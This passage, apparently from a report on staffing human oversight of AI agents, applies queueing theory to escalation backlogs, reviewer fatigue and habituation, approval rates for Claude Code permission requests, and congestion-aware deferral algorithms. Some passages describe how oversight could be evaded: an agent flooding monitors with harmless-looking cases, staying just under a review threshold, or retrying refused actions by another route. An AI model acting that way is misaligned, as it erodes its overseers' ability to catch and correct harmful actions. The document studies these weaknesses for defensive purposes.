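|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers with separate queues | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 4 teams of 5 | 62% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1 team of 20 | 34% | 37 seconds |

Pooling makes the wait about 50 times shorter without making anyone work faster. With separate queues, one reviewer can sit idle while a case waits for another reviewer. A shared queue prevents that if every reviewer can handle every kind of case. If only two of the 20 can judge cybersecurity cases, those cases wait as long as they would with a team of two.

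Agents keep producing cases after reviewers go home, though. If the 1,000 cases arrive evenly over 24 hours and all the reviewers work the same six hours, about 750 cases are waiting when the shift starts. New cases keep arriving, so the team needs 4.7 hours to clear the backlog. The backlog averages 355 cases over the day, so by Little's law the mean wait is 8.5 hours. Staggering the shifts so that five reviewers are always on duty would cut the mean wait to 4.5 minutes with the same staff and total hours, though night work may be harder to arrange.

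Many cases can wait too long even when the mean wait is short. In Besanson's worked example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more is refused if no manager decides on it within ten minutes. Besanson tests whether such a rule is workable by comparing the mean wait with the time limit. With five reviewers on duty around the clock, the mean wait would be 4.5 minutes, which passes easily, but under the Erlang C assumptions about 15% of cases would still wait more than ten minutes.

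Erlang C can also be badly wrong when arrivals aren't random. *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (2011) used the real gaps between requests to model a software support team whose requests took two days each on average. With eight people, the team would be busy 98.2% of the time and requests would wait 26.3 working days. The study found that assuming random arrivals grossly underestimated the waits. For eight people, Erlang C gives about 13 days, half the study's figure.

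### How long a queue takes to settle

All these formulas give long-run averages, so they are useful only if the queue has time to reach them. A first-order step with rate constant k settles in about 1/k, however much material flows through it. Blanc and van Doorn, in *Relaxation times for queueing systems*, give the same result for a stage with unlimited servers. For a single server with random arrivals and exponential service times, the settling time is instead

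1/(μ(1 − √ρ)²)

This is the time over which the gap between the queue's current and long-run behaviour eventually shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. The table compares a reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour with a first-order step that has the same rate.

| Utilization | Mean wait | Settling time, reviewer | Settling time, first-order step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 1.2 hours | 6 minutes |
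| 0.9 | 54 minutes | 38 hours | 6 minutes |
| 0.95 | 1.9 hours | 156 hours | 6 minutes |

A busy reviewer clears a backlog slowly because almost all the work goes into new arrivals. If a surge leaves 20 extra cases, a reviewer who finishes 10 cases an hour and receives 9 reduces the backlog by only one an hour, so recovery takes 20 hours. With 5 arrivals an hour, it takes 4 hours.

The abstract of *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* (1955) describes the same pattern. Near full load, the average queue grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), but the time to return to that average grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)². Halving the spare capacity, 1 − ρ, roughly doubles the wait and quadruples the recovery time.

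Blanc and van Doorn show that a busy queue approaches its long-run state somewhat faster than the settling-time formula suggests. A common approximation treats the backlog as a continuous random walk. Under this approximation, a queue that starts empty at a utilization of 0.9 gets about two-thirds of the way to its average length after eight hours, and 94% of the way after 38. If a reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, it would still not have settled by the end of the working day.

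Queues with larger teams settle faster. Above a certain load (about 0.5 for ten servers), Blanc and van Doorn's formula for a team is the single-server formula with the whole team's service rate in place of μ. With arrivals only during working hours, the queue for the 20 reviewers in the example would settle in about 40 minutes at a utilization of 0.83, but would take nearly 8 hours at 0.95, which is longer than their shift.

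The steady-state approximation can therefore fail for human review even when the average load is below capacity, because a busy queue may never approach its steady state if the load changes within the day. Suppose the lone reviewer works eight hours and receives 13 cases an hour for the first four and 5 an hour for the rest. The average utilization is 0.9. Ignoring random variation, the backlog reaches 12 at midday and is gone by mid-afternoon. If the busy half comes second, the average is the same but 12 cases are left waiting overnight. A formula that uses only the daily average gives the same result for both days.

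In security operations centres, surges may matter more than the average load. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious operational failures to occasional surges in intrusion detection alerts rather than to typical alert rates.

Capacity can also change over time. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) fitted a queueing model with changing rates to about six years of one organisation's records of software vulnerabilities. The number of people working on them stayed near 110, but they went from finishing roughly 33 jobs a day to about 14. They could have comfortably handled 20 new jobs a day at first but would have fallen behind by the end, and a headcount would not have shown the change.

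### What controls the wait

Control coefficients work for waits too, but their values are very different from those in chemistry. Written in terms of rates, the single-reviewer wait is W = λ/(μ(μ − λ)). Differentiating its logarithm gives

- for review speed: ∂ ln W / ∂ ln μ = −(1 + 1/(1 − ρ))
- for arrivals: ∂ ln W / ∂ ln λ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At a utilization of 0.5, the coefficients are −3 for review speed and 2 for arrivals. At 0.9 they are −11 and 10. These are rates of change for very small steps. Because the curve is so steep at 0.9, the effects of a full one percent step differ slightly from the coefficients, with one percent faster review cutting the wait by 10% and one percent more arrivals lengthening it by 11%.

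In a chain of first-order steps, no step's control over the completion time can exceed one. Here review speed has a control of 11, so it affects the wait 11 times as much as it would if the wait were simply proportional to the service time. The summation rule holds only if the arrival rate is also counted, because its control is −10 and 11 − 10 = 1. If arrivals and reviews both speed up by one percent, the whole process runs one percent faster and waits get one percent shorter. The same argument applies to the Pollaczek-Khinchine, Kingman and Erlang C formulas if the variability stays the same. Chemists can leave arrivals out for first-order steps because the time a molecule takes doesn't depend on how many others arrive.

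Reducing escalations is therefore almost as effective as speeding up review. At a utilization of 0.9, cutting the share of actions the monitor escalates from 1% to 0.99% would shorten the lone reviewer's queue by about a tenth.

The example team of 20 is small enough that one person makes a large difference to the wait. If items arrive only during working hours, adding a 21st reviewer would cut the mean wait from 37 seconds to 19. With two of the 20 absent, the mean wait would rise to 3 minutes. With three absent, it would rise to 16 minutes, although a queue that busy would take days to settle at that average.

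### Priority for urgent cases

An operator who can't shorten the queue can let urgent cases go first. Let ρ₁ be the utilization due to urgent cases alone, and R the average time left on the review in progress, counting zero when the reviewer is idle. If reviewers finish the case in hand before they take an urgent one, the mean waits are

- urgent cases: R/(1 − ρ₁)
- other cases: R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

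For the lone reviewer at a utilization of 0.9, R is 5.4 minutes. If 20% of cases are urgent, the urgent ones wait 6.6 minutes on average instead of 54, and the others wait 66. The average over all cases is still 54 minutes, because the reviewer does the same work in a different order. If false alarms raise the urgent share to 60%, urgent cases wait 12 minutes and the others nearly two hours.

Hospitals have tested this arrangement with software that scans medical images and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) modelled it for the US Food and Drug Administration in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. In their main case, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per image on average, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software flags 95% of diseased images and 11% of healthy ones, rates typical of approved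 devices. The radiologist interrupts other work to read a flagged image.

The software shortened diseased patients' waits by only a few minutes at a utilization of 0.3 but by about 36 minutes at 0.8. At 0.8, everyone would wait 40 minutes on average without the software. With it, the standard formulas give waits of about 2 minutes for flagged images and 49 minutes for the rest. The 5% of diseased patients whom the software misses are in the second group, so they wait longer than they would without it.

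*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulates a university hospital's workflow and describes the delays for missed urgent cases as extreme and dangerous. An operator can limit such delays by moving any case to the front once it has waited a set time, though flagged cases then lose some of the benefit.

Patients with other urgent conditions also wait longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier work that had measured this delay. Their paper, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled one radiologist at a utilization of 0.8 with 30-minute reads. Software checked for a blocked brain artery, but no software checked for one type of bleeding around the brain. At the best setting, with a false-positive rate of about 20%, patients with the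 bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without the software. As the false-positive rate rose further, their extra delay grew to about 50 minutes and the benefit to patients with a blocked artery shrank.

Once software was added for the bleeding patients, they waited less instead of more. But when the model included a third condition that no software looked for, patients with that condition waited much longer. Similarly, an oversight pipeline with a good detector for data theft and none for sabotage could take longer to discover sabotage.

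Results from working hospitals vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, reports one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. In a study that *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites, the time to a finished report fell only from 67 minutes to 59. The two studies measured different things, but part of the gap may reflect how long patients waited before, since giving a case priority can't save more time than it would have spent waiting.

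Giving urgent cases priority delays the others only slightly if the urgent group stays small. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* simulated the reordering of 848 biopsies from the health service in Wales, where the median turnaround for routine cases was as long as 26 working days at one site. The software flagged all 40 cancers, including six in the routine pile, and wrongly flagged 23 other cases as cancer, so 7% of cases would get priority. Priority multiplies the others' wait by 1/(1 − ρ₁), where ρ₁ is the utilization due to urgent cases. Even at a total utilization of 0.9, the others would wait only about 7% longer.

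### Queues in security operations centres

Security operations centres resemble oversight pipelines more closely than hospitals do, because automated detectors produce nearly all their cases. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces alert fatigue to a conflict between detection rules designed to miss nothing and analysts' limited time.

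Managers of these centres often plan for a busy queue and keep some capacity in reserve. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) describes analysts who spend 80% of a shift on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing new detection rules. Managers set the arrival rate just below what the analysts can handle in that 80%. When alerts surge, managers first use the other 20%, then some of their own time, then on-call staff.

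The reserve shortens the time needed to clear a backlog by more than its size suggests. Suppose an analyst working at 80% effort clears 10 alerts an hour and receives 9. At full effort the analyst clears 12.5 an hour, so the surplus over arrivals rises from 1 an hour to 3.5, and a backlog of 20 takes 5.7 hours to clear instead of 20. An oversight team whose reviewers already spend the whole day on cases has no such reserve.

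Automation can also take work out of the queue, which shortens the wait for every case that remains. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024) used real data from a security operations centre to test a system that removes some of the harmless alerts, groups similar ones and matches each group to a suitable analyst. Over an eight-hour shift, the backlog was 60% smaller than with the centre's existing method. Prioritising cases can't by itself shrink the backlog when all cases take about equally long to review, because the same amount of work remains.

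## Rework and tired reviewers

The calculations for the example pipeline so far assume that each case needs one review, and that reviewers work at the same speed and with the same care however busy they are. In practice, some cases come back for another review, and reviewers change how they work when cases pile up.

### Cases that come back

Suppose a share p of reviewed cases returns to the same team, and that a case which has already returned is as likely as any other to return again. Out of λ new cases a day, pλ come back at least once, p²λ at least twice, and so on. The team's daily number of reviews is λ(1 + p + p² + …), which equals

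λ/(1 − p)

The 20 reviewers in the example pipeline receive 1,000 new cases a day and can finish 1,200. If 10% of cases return for another review, they have 1,111 reviews to do each day, and utilization rises from 0.83 to 0.93. If more than one case in six returns, the backlog grows without limit.

Returns can also slow a chain of first-order steps, as when B turns back into A, but they never overload it.

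In a queue, even a few returns can add a lot of delay. Suppose one reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour and receives 8, with random arrivals and exponential service times. The average case spends 30 minutes at the stage, including the review. If 10% of cases go to the back of the queue for another review, the average doubles to an hour, because the reviewer can now close only 9 cases an hour and spare capacity falls from 2 cases an hour to 1. Bartolucci and Vivo trace the theory of such queues back to a 1963 paper by Takács.

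Some work returns to review because an agent tries again after a refusal. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, so each refusal can produce another action to check. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops Claude and asks a person. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so retries after false alarms add little load.

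A retry doesn't always look like the original request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one person refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with another approach. A log that counts each attempt as a new case would not show these attempts as rework.

Reviewers cause returns when they ask for more information or changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. At first, the reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of reviews. If each request led to another review, there would be 13% more reviews than submissions. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 5.6%, which would add 6%. Reviewers who become less demanding therefore have less work coming back, which can look like better efficiency.

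### When AI help lengthens the queue

Cases also return because someone made a mistake, and correcting it can take far longer than the original review. Bartolucci and Vivo built a model of this problem. Tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and a team supplies C hours of attention per hour. The team can handle each task in one of two ways:

- **Manually.** A task takes τ_H hours of attention on average.
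- **With AI.** An AI writes a draft at almost no human cost, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. With probability p(r), an error escapes the check and later costs the team another μ_R hours on average. The average total is τ_A = r + p(r) × μ_R.

In oversight, the draft could be an AI's report on a flagged case. If a reviewer spends time r checking it, the chance that an error escapes is p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr), where p₀ is the chance without any check, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the check, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Longer checks catch more errors, with diminishing returns.

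The model counts correction time as part of the original task, so a few tasks take very long. Let c_H² and c_A² measure the variability of handling times, as in the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula. That formula implies that AI shortens the average wait only if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A/C)/(1 − λτ_H/C)

The left side measures how much more variable handling times are with AI. The right side measures how much extra variability the team can absorb without longer waits, given the time AI saves. If AI saves time on average but the left side is larger, tasks wait longer even though they take less work.

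In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, C is 1 and a manual task takes an hour, with little variation (c_H² = 0.10). Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses, and correcting one takes 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. The average handling time falls to 51 minutes, but handling times vary much more (c_A² = 1.25). The table shows the formula's results in minutes.

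| Tasks per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, with AI | Wait plus handling, manual | Wait plus handling, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 12 | 68 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| 0.76 | 105 | 105 | 165 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, tasks wait longer with AI. Above that, the time saved matters more than the added variability.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare only the waits. The last two columns add the handling time, which makes AI look better. AI shortens the total at most arrival rates and adds no more than about a minute at the others. The total is usually more relevant to oversight, because an agent can go on doing harm until a reviewer reaches a decision.

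In the model, if all tasks are alike, the wait is shortest when the team uses a single method for all of them. A mix of methods can be better when AI suits some cases but not others, which seems likely in oversight.

### Why busy reviewers check less

So far r has been fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer decide how long to check each draft. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the probability π that the draft contains an error. An escaped error costs K, and an hour of checking costs θ because it delays everything else in the queue. If a long enough check can catch any error, the reviewer should choose r to minimise

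θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

This is positive only if π is greater than θ/(κK). The reviewer passes drafts below that threshold unchecked, and checks the others until the remaining risk falls to the threshold.

As the queue gets busier, an hour of checking delays more work, so θ rises and the threshold rises with it. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, κ and K are both 2. When risky drafts become more common, utilization rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the threshold from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error would get a 31-minute check at the lower utilization and none at the higher, even though the team has plenty of spare capacity in both cases.

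This behaviour is rational given the costs in the formula, and it depends heavily on K. For the same θ, a reviewer who considers a missed error 1,000 times as costly has a threshold 1,000 times lower. Reviewers see the queue every day but may seldom hear about the errors they missed, so the K they act on could be much lower than the true cost to their organisation. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that an adversary who learns the threshold can stay just below it, and they suggest choosing some checks at random.

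### When AI help relieves an overloaded team

A team whose backlog keeps growing needs less work per case. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI provides this under two conditions:

1. The AI route takes less human time than manual work, counting both checks and corrections: r + p(r) × μ_R < τ_H.
2. The team uses AI for a large enough share of tasks, x, where x > (λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A)).

If λτ_A is at least C, even using AI for every task won't stop the backlog from growing.

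When the monitors in the example pipeline escalate 1.3% of actions, the team has 1,300 cases a day, which take 130 hours to review, but it only has 120 hours. Suppose an AI report cuts the review from 6 minutes to 3, but 5% of these reviews miss an error that later takes 30 minutes to correct. The average time per case, including corrections, is then 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 minutes. Using AI reports for every case would save 32.5 hours a day, so the team needs them for at least 31% of cases to save the 10 hours it is short. If 10% of reviews missed an error, the average would be 6 minutes, the same as before, and AI reports would save no time.

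This calculation is reliable only if the corrections come back to the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI looks more efficient than it is when the corrections fall on someone else. The problem is worse in oversight because harm that a reviewer misses may surface months later or never, so a team that misses more would appear to have more capacity.

The paper presents a model, not a field study, and its numbers are illustrative. To test the conditions on a real team, an operator would have to record all the human time each case takes, including later corrections. The longest corrections are rare, so the operator would need a long record to measure how much that time varies.

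### A simulated reviewer who tires

The reviewer in that model chooses to check less, whereas *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates one who gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action's risk, and those at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

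A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions should be escalated to let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
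|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the system let through 57% of the dangerous actions when it escalated everything, but 42% when it escalated only 64% of actions. Every safe action the reviewer reads leaves less attention for dangerous actions that may come later.

We can apply the same curve to the example pipeline, where each reviewer handles 50 cases a day. If reviewers start each day fresh, have a capacity of 25 and meet harmful cases at random points in the day, they catch 87% of them. At 60 cases a day, the most they have time for, they catch 79%. If the ten extra cases were all false alarms, the team would do 20% more work and catch fewer harmful cases.

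Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. The finding that too much escalation is harmful follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break, and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary traffic. The simulation shows that a limit like this could matter, but finding where it lies requires measurements of real reviewers.

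### Speed and overwork in hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how load affects people comes from hospitals. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) analysed about 17,000 patient transports and 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at a US teaching hospital. When load rose by 20%, transport staff worked about 3% faster. In the surgery unit, stays were about 20% shorter when load was 10% higher, partly because patients went home earlier than their condition would predict.

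The extra speed didn't last. Transport staff slowed down after four unusually busy hours. After a week with load one percentage point above normal, surgery patients stayed about 2% longer. A rise of ten percentage points in overwork was also associated with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in the hospital death rate, which averaged 6.8%. These are correlations, though the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were.

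So the service time, s, depends on load. A short surge can raise a team's capacity, but a long one can lower it. Even the increase may be too small to help much. If the 20 reviewers worked 3% faster, they would finish about 1,237 cases a day, well short of 1,300.

Faster work also makes a bottleneck harder to find. Using two years of data from 203 California hospitals, Tucker and Berry Jaeker (2017) describe how patients' time in hospital can rise with utilization and then fall again as busy staff speed up. Shorter times at a review stage might therefore be a sign that its reviewers are under strain.

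### Missing what is rare

Even reviewers who aren't tired can miss harmful cases because such cases are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%.

People may miss more targets when targets are rare because they get worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they want stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent", with no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from harmless items. The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated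 the average.

Wanting stronger evidence before flagging a rare event is reasonable if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, because most suspicions about rare events are wrong. It is a bad policy if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in oversight. The experiments used images and simple shapes, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for someone reading an agent's transcript. A monitor with fewer false alarms shortens the queue and makes harmful cases less rare within it, which should also help reviewers catch them if they respond as people did in the experiments.

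Planting known targets can also help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding displays with planted Ts improved detection of the real ones. When people had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real kind. Planted cases of data theft might therefore do little to improve detection of sabotage. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

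### Is fast approval careless?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they push back when they have something to consider. But people can reject a plan over taste, so the comparison doesn't show that they judge danger well.

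The 97% approval rate could result from either careless or careful review, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. The more important measure is how many dangerous requests people approve, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

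Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is consistent with fatigue or habit. But even early on, when Turan's simulated reviewer would have caught everything, about 83% of them got through. Rest breaks alone would therefore not stop most dangerous commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making its automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so differences in users or tasks could explain some of the gap.

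A smaller experiment found more careful reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to rule on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the seven others, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Some of the 40% may reflect what people wanted, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't called for but many travellers would welcome.

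Yan's results also count against a simple fatigue explanation, because people who received fewer requests were not more careful. Another group wrote standing rules in advance and then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. This group approved 67% of the requests it received for actions that went beyond the task. The two groups didn't face identical sets of requests, though, because the rules settled some actions automatically.

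As reviewers gain experience, their approvals could become more careless or better informed. The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved 27.9% of agents' submissions at first and 42.4% by the end, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But better code would also have drawn fewer comments, because it has fewer faults to find. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

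Even alert, careful reviewers sometimes approve bad actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Extra effort can also fail if reviewers put it into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people who supervised a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific problem.

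An operator can find out which explanation for fast approval applies by planting dangerous cases at random points in the queue. If reviewers approve planted cases that they refuse when they have time to read the same material properly, their fast approval is careless. If they still approve the cases with more time, but refuse them once the request shows what the action would do, the original request didn't explain the action well enough. A catch rate that falls during the shift suggests fatigue or habit.

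Fast approval is correct if reviewers catch nearly all the planted cases at their normal speed and a careful second reading of ordinary approvals finds few mistakes. The second reading isn't enough by itself. If it found no harm in 300 random approvals, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals were harmful. But if only one case in a thousand is harmful before review, a reviewer who approved everything would probably pass that test.

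Planting one case per reviewer per day would take 2 of the example team's 120 hours. After a month, the operator would have about 600 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm in the planted cases. It could also be too high for a team that doesn't normally get planted cases, since Becker and colleagues found that planting cases makes people more likely to spot real targets.

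## Letting the backlog decide what is sent to humans

The calculations so far assume that the monitors escalate the same share of actions however many cases are waiting. An operator can instead have them escalate a smaller share as the backlog grows, so that the reviewers' speed determines how many cases they receive.

In a one-way series of reactions, a backlog can't affect the step that feeds it. In A → B → C, A reacts at the rate k₁A however much B has built up, and changing k₂ has no effect on the first step. Some metabolic pathways are a closer match to a pipeline that responds to its backlog, because a product made late in the pathway slows an earlier enzyme.

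Suppose the monitors in the example pipeline flag 1.3% of actions, or 1,300 a day, and staggered shifts spread the team's 1,200 daily reviews evenly over day and night. When the backlog is B, the monitors escalate only a fraction 1 − B/1,300 of the flagged cases. In cases per day, and ignoring random variation, the backlog then changes at the rate

dB/dt = 1,300 × (1 − B/1,300) − 1,200 = 100 − B

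With a fixed escalation fraction, setting this rate to zero gave an equation with no solution. Now the backlog settles at 100 cases, as quickly as a first-order step with a rate constant of 1 per day. The monitors escalate 1% more cases if the reviewers work 1% faster, but no more if the agents take 1% more actions. The drawback is that 100 flagged cases a day get no review.

The same rule works badly if all the reviewers work a single six-hour shift. The backlog that forms overnight counts as overload under the rule, so by the same equation it declines about 350 cases a day instead of 100. The reviewers then clear the backlog a little over four hours into the shift and have time to spare. A better rule would compare the backlog with what the team can clear in its next shift.

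### Two fixed thresholds

Social media companies have long had far more posts than people to review them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer.

The usual rule gives each post a harm score and sets two fixed thresholds. The system removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. An oversight pipeline could use the same rule to block, allow or escalate an agent's actions. Lykouris and Weng think the methods Meta's researchers have published mostly follow this rule, although Meta also ranks the waiting cases by predicted views, severity and review time.

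Fixed thresholds suit only one combination of traffic and staffing. Suppose the example team's thresholds send 1,000 cases to reviewers on a normal day. If five of the 20 reviewers are absent, the others can finish only 900, and the backlog grows. On a quiet day with 600 cases, half the team's time goes unused, when reviewers could have spent it catching the monitors' mistakes on cases just outside the thresholds.

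Another problem is that an average score doesn't measure how much individual cases vary. Suppose actions are scored by the net harm of allowing them, so useful actions have negative scores. One type of action scores 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Its average is zero, so it looks borderline and in need of review, but allowing every such action adds only 0.05 net harm per case compared with perfect decisions. Another type scores 10 in 5% of cases and −1 in the rest. Its average of −0.45 looks safer, but allowing every such action adds 0.5 net harm per case, so reviewing this type prevents ten times as much harm.

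### Comparing the value of a review with its delay

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm makes this comparison for every post. It divides time into short periods and posts into K types. Posts of type k have a lifetime of ℓₖ periods, after which nobody views them. Each post has a cost per period, positive if harmful and negative if harmless. In the basic version, the algorithm is given the distribution of costs within each type, but only a reviewer can discover the cost of a particular post.

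1. When a post arrives, the algorithm makes a default decision. It removes the post if the average cost for its type is positive, and otherwise leaves it up.
2. It estimates how much this default loses per period, rₖ. Leaving up every post of a type allows some harm, and removing every one loses some harmless posts. The default is whichever loses less. If nobody reviews the post, the expected loss over its lifetime is rₖℓₖ.
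3. It estimates the delay that one more case would add from Qₖ, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. It escalates the post if βrₖℓₖ ≥ Qₖ, and otherwise the default stands.
4. The next review goes to the type with the largest μₖQₖ, where μₖ is the speed at which a reviewer handles that type. Within the type, the oldest post goes first.
5. The reviewer finds the true cost and reverses the default if it was wrong.

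The constant β sets how long a queue the algorithm tolerates. Lykouris and Weng recommend 1/√(Kℓ_max), where ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

One of their simulations has two types of post, with average costs of −1 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a lifetime of 500 periods, the loss from leaving a post unreviewed is about 42 for the first type and 175 for the second. Multiplying these losses by β gives 1.3 and 5.5, so the algorithm escalates a post of the first type only if at most one is waiting, and a post of the second type only if at most five are.

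The guarantee concerns *regret*, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised planner who has the same reviewers but knows all the arrival rates and staffing in advance and reviews posts without delay. Lykouris and Weng first consider a case in which one post arrives every period and the reviewers can finish half of the posts. If no posts are sent for review, regret is at least rℓ/2. It is still at least rℓ/6 if every post is sent, because the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to the lifetime.

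For their algorithm, regret grows at most in proportion to

w√(Kℓ_max) + K

Here w is the number of periods within which the planner can match posts to reviewers' time. Making lifetimes 100 times as long raises this limit only about tenfold. The square root arises because the best β balances two losses. A higher β makes posts wait longer, and a lower one leaves reviewers idle more often. No deterministic rule that stays the same over time can do much better, since Lykouris and Weng found a case in which every such rule has a regret of at least √ℓ_max/6.

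The guarantee is weaker for a team that works a single shift. A planner that can save overnight cases for the morning needs a w that covers the whole night, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to w.

Lykouris and Weng also compared the algorithm with five rules that ignore congestion. An average of 0.6 posts arrived per period. Reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods, then 0.1 per period for the next 1,000, in a repeating cycle. The algorithm's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the other rules' regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

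One of the five rules adjusted to arrival rates and staffing but not to the queue itself, and it still did much worse. This was probably because it escalated exactly as many posts as the reviewers could handle on average, which left no spare capacity for random variation.

The model assumes perfect reviewers and known lifetimes. An oversight team may not know how long a harmful action will keep doing damage, and an error in ℓₖ directly changes the escalation rule. An agent could also exploit the rule by producing many suspicious but harmless cases, which would make the monitors less likely to escalate a harmful one. Counting only cases of the same type limits this, but a large backlog of one type would still delay the others, because reviewers take the most backed-up type first.

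Counting each type separately stops working when there are very many types, because the algorithm always escalates a post if no others of its type are waiting. With 10,000 types, the queue could grow to 10,000 posts. Lykouris and Weng's extended version groups types that take about equally long to review and keeps one count per group.

### Cases that nobody labels

Reviewers' decisions also train the monitor. Lykouris and Weng quote Meta as saying that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. But reviewers label only the cases that the monitor escalates, a pattern statisticians call *selective sampling*. If the monitor wrongly classifies a type of case as harmless and never escalates it, no reviewer's label will correct the mistake.

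A backlog makes this worse because, if reviewers take cases in order, the monitor can't learn from a new kind of case until they have cleared the ones ahead of it. In the example pipeline, after a year at 1.3% with a fixed escalation fraction, this delay would be about a month. A rule that declines cases when the queue is long shortens the delay, but it also removes the lower-scoring cases from the training data, and it removes more of them on busy days.

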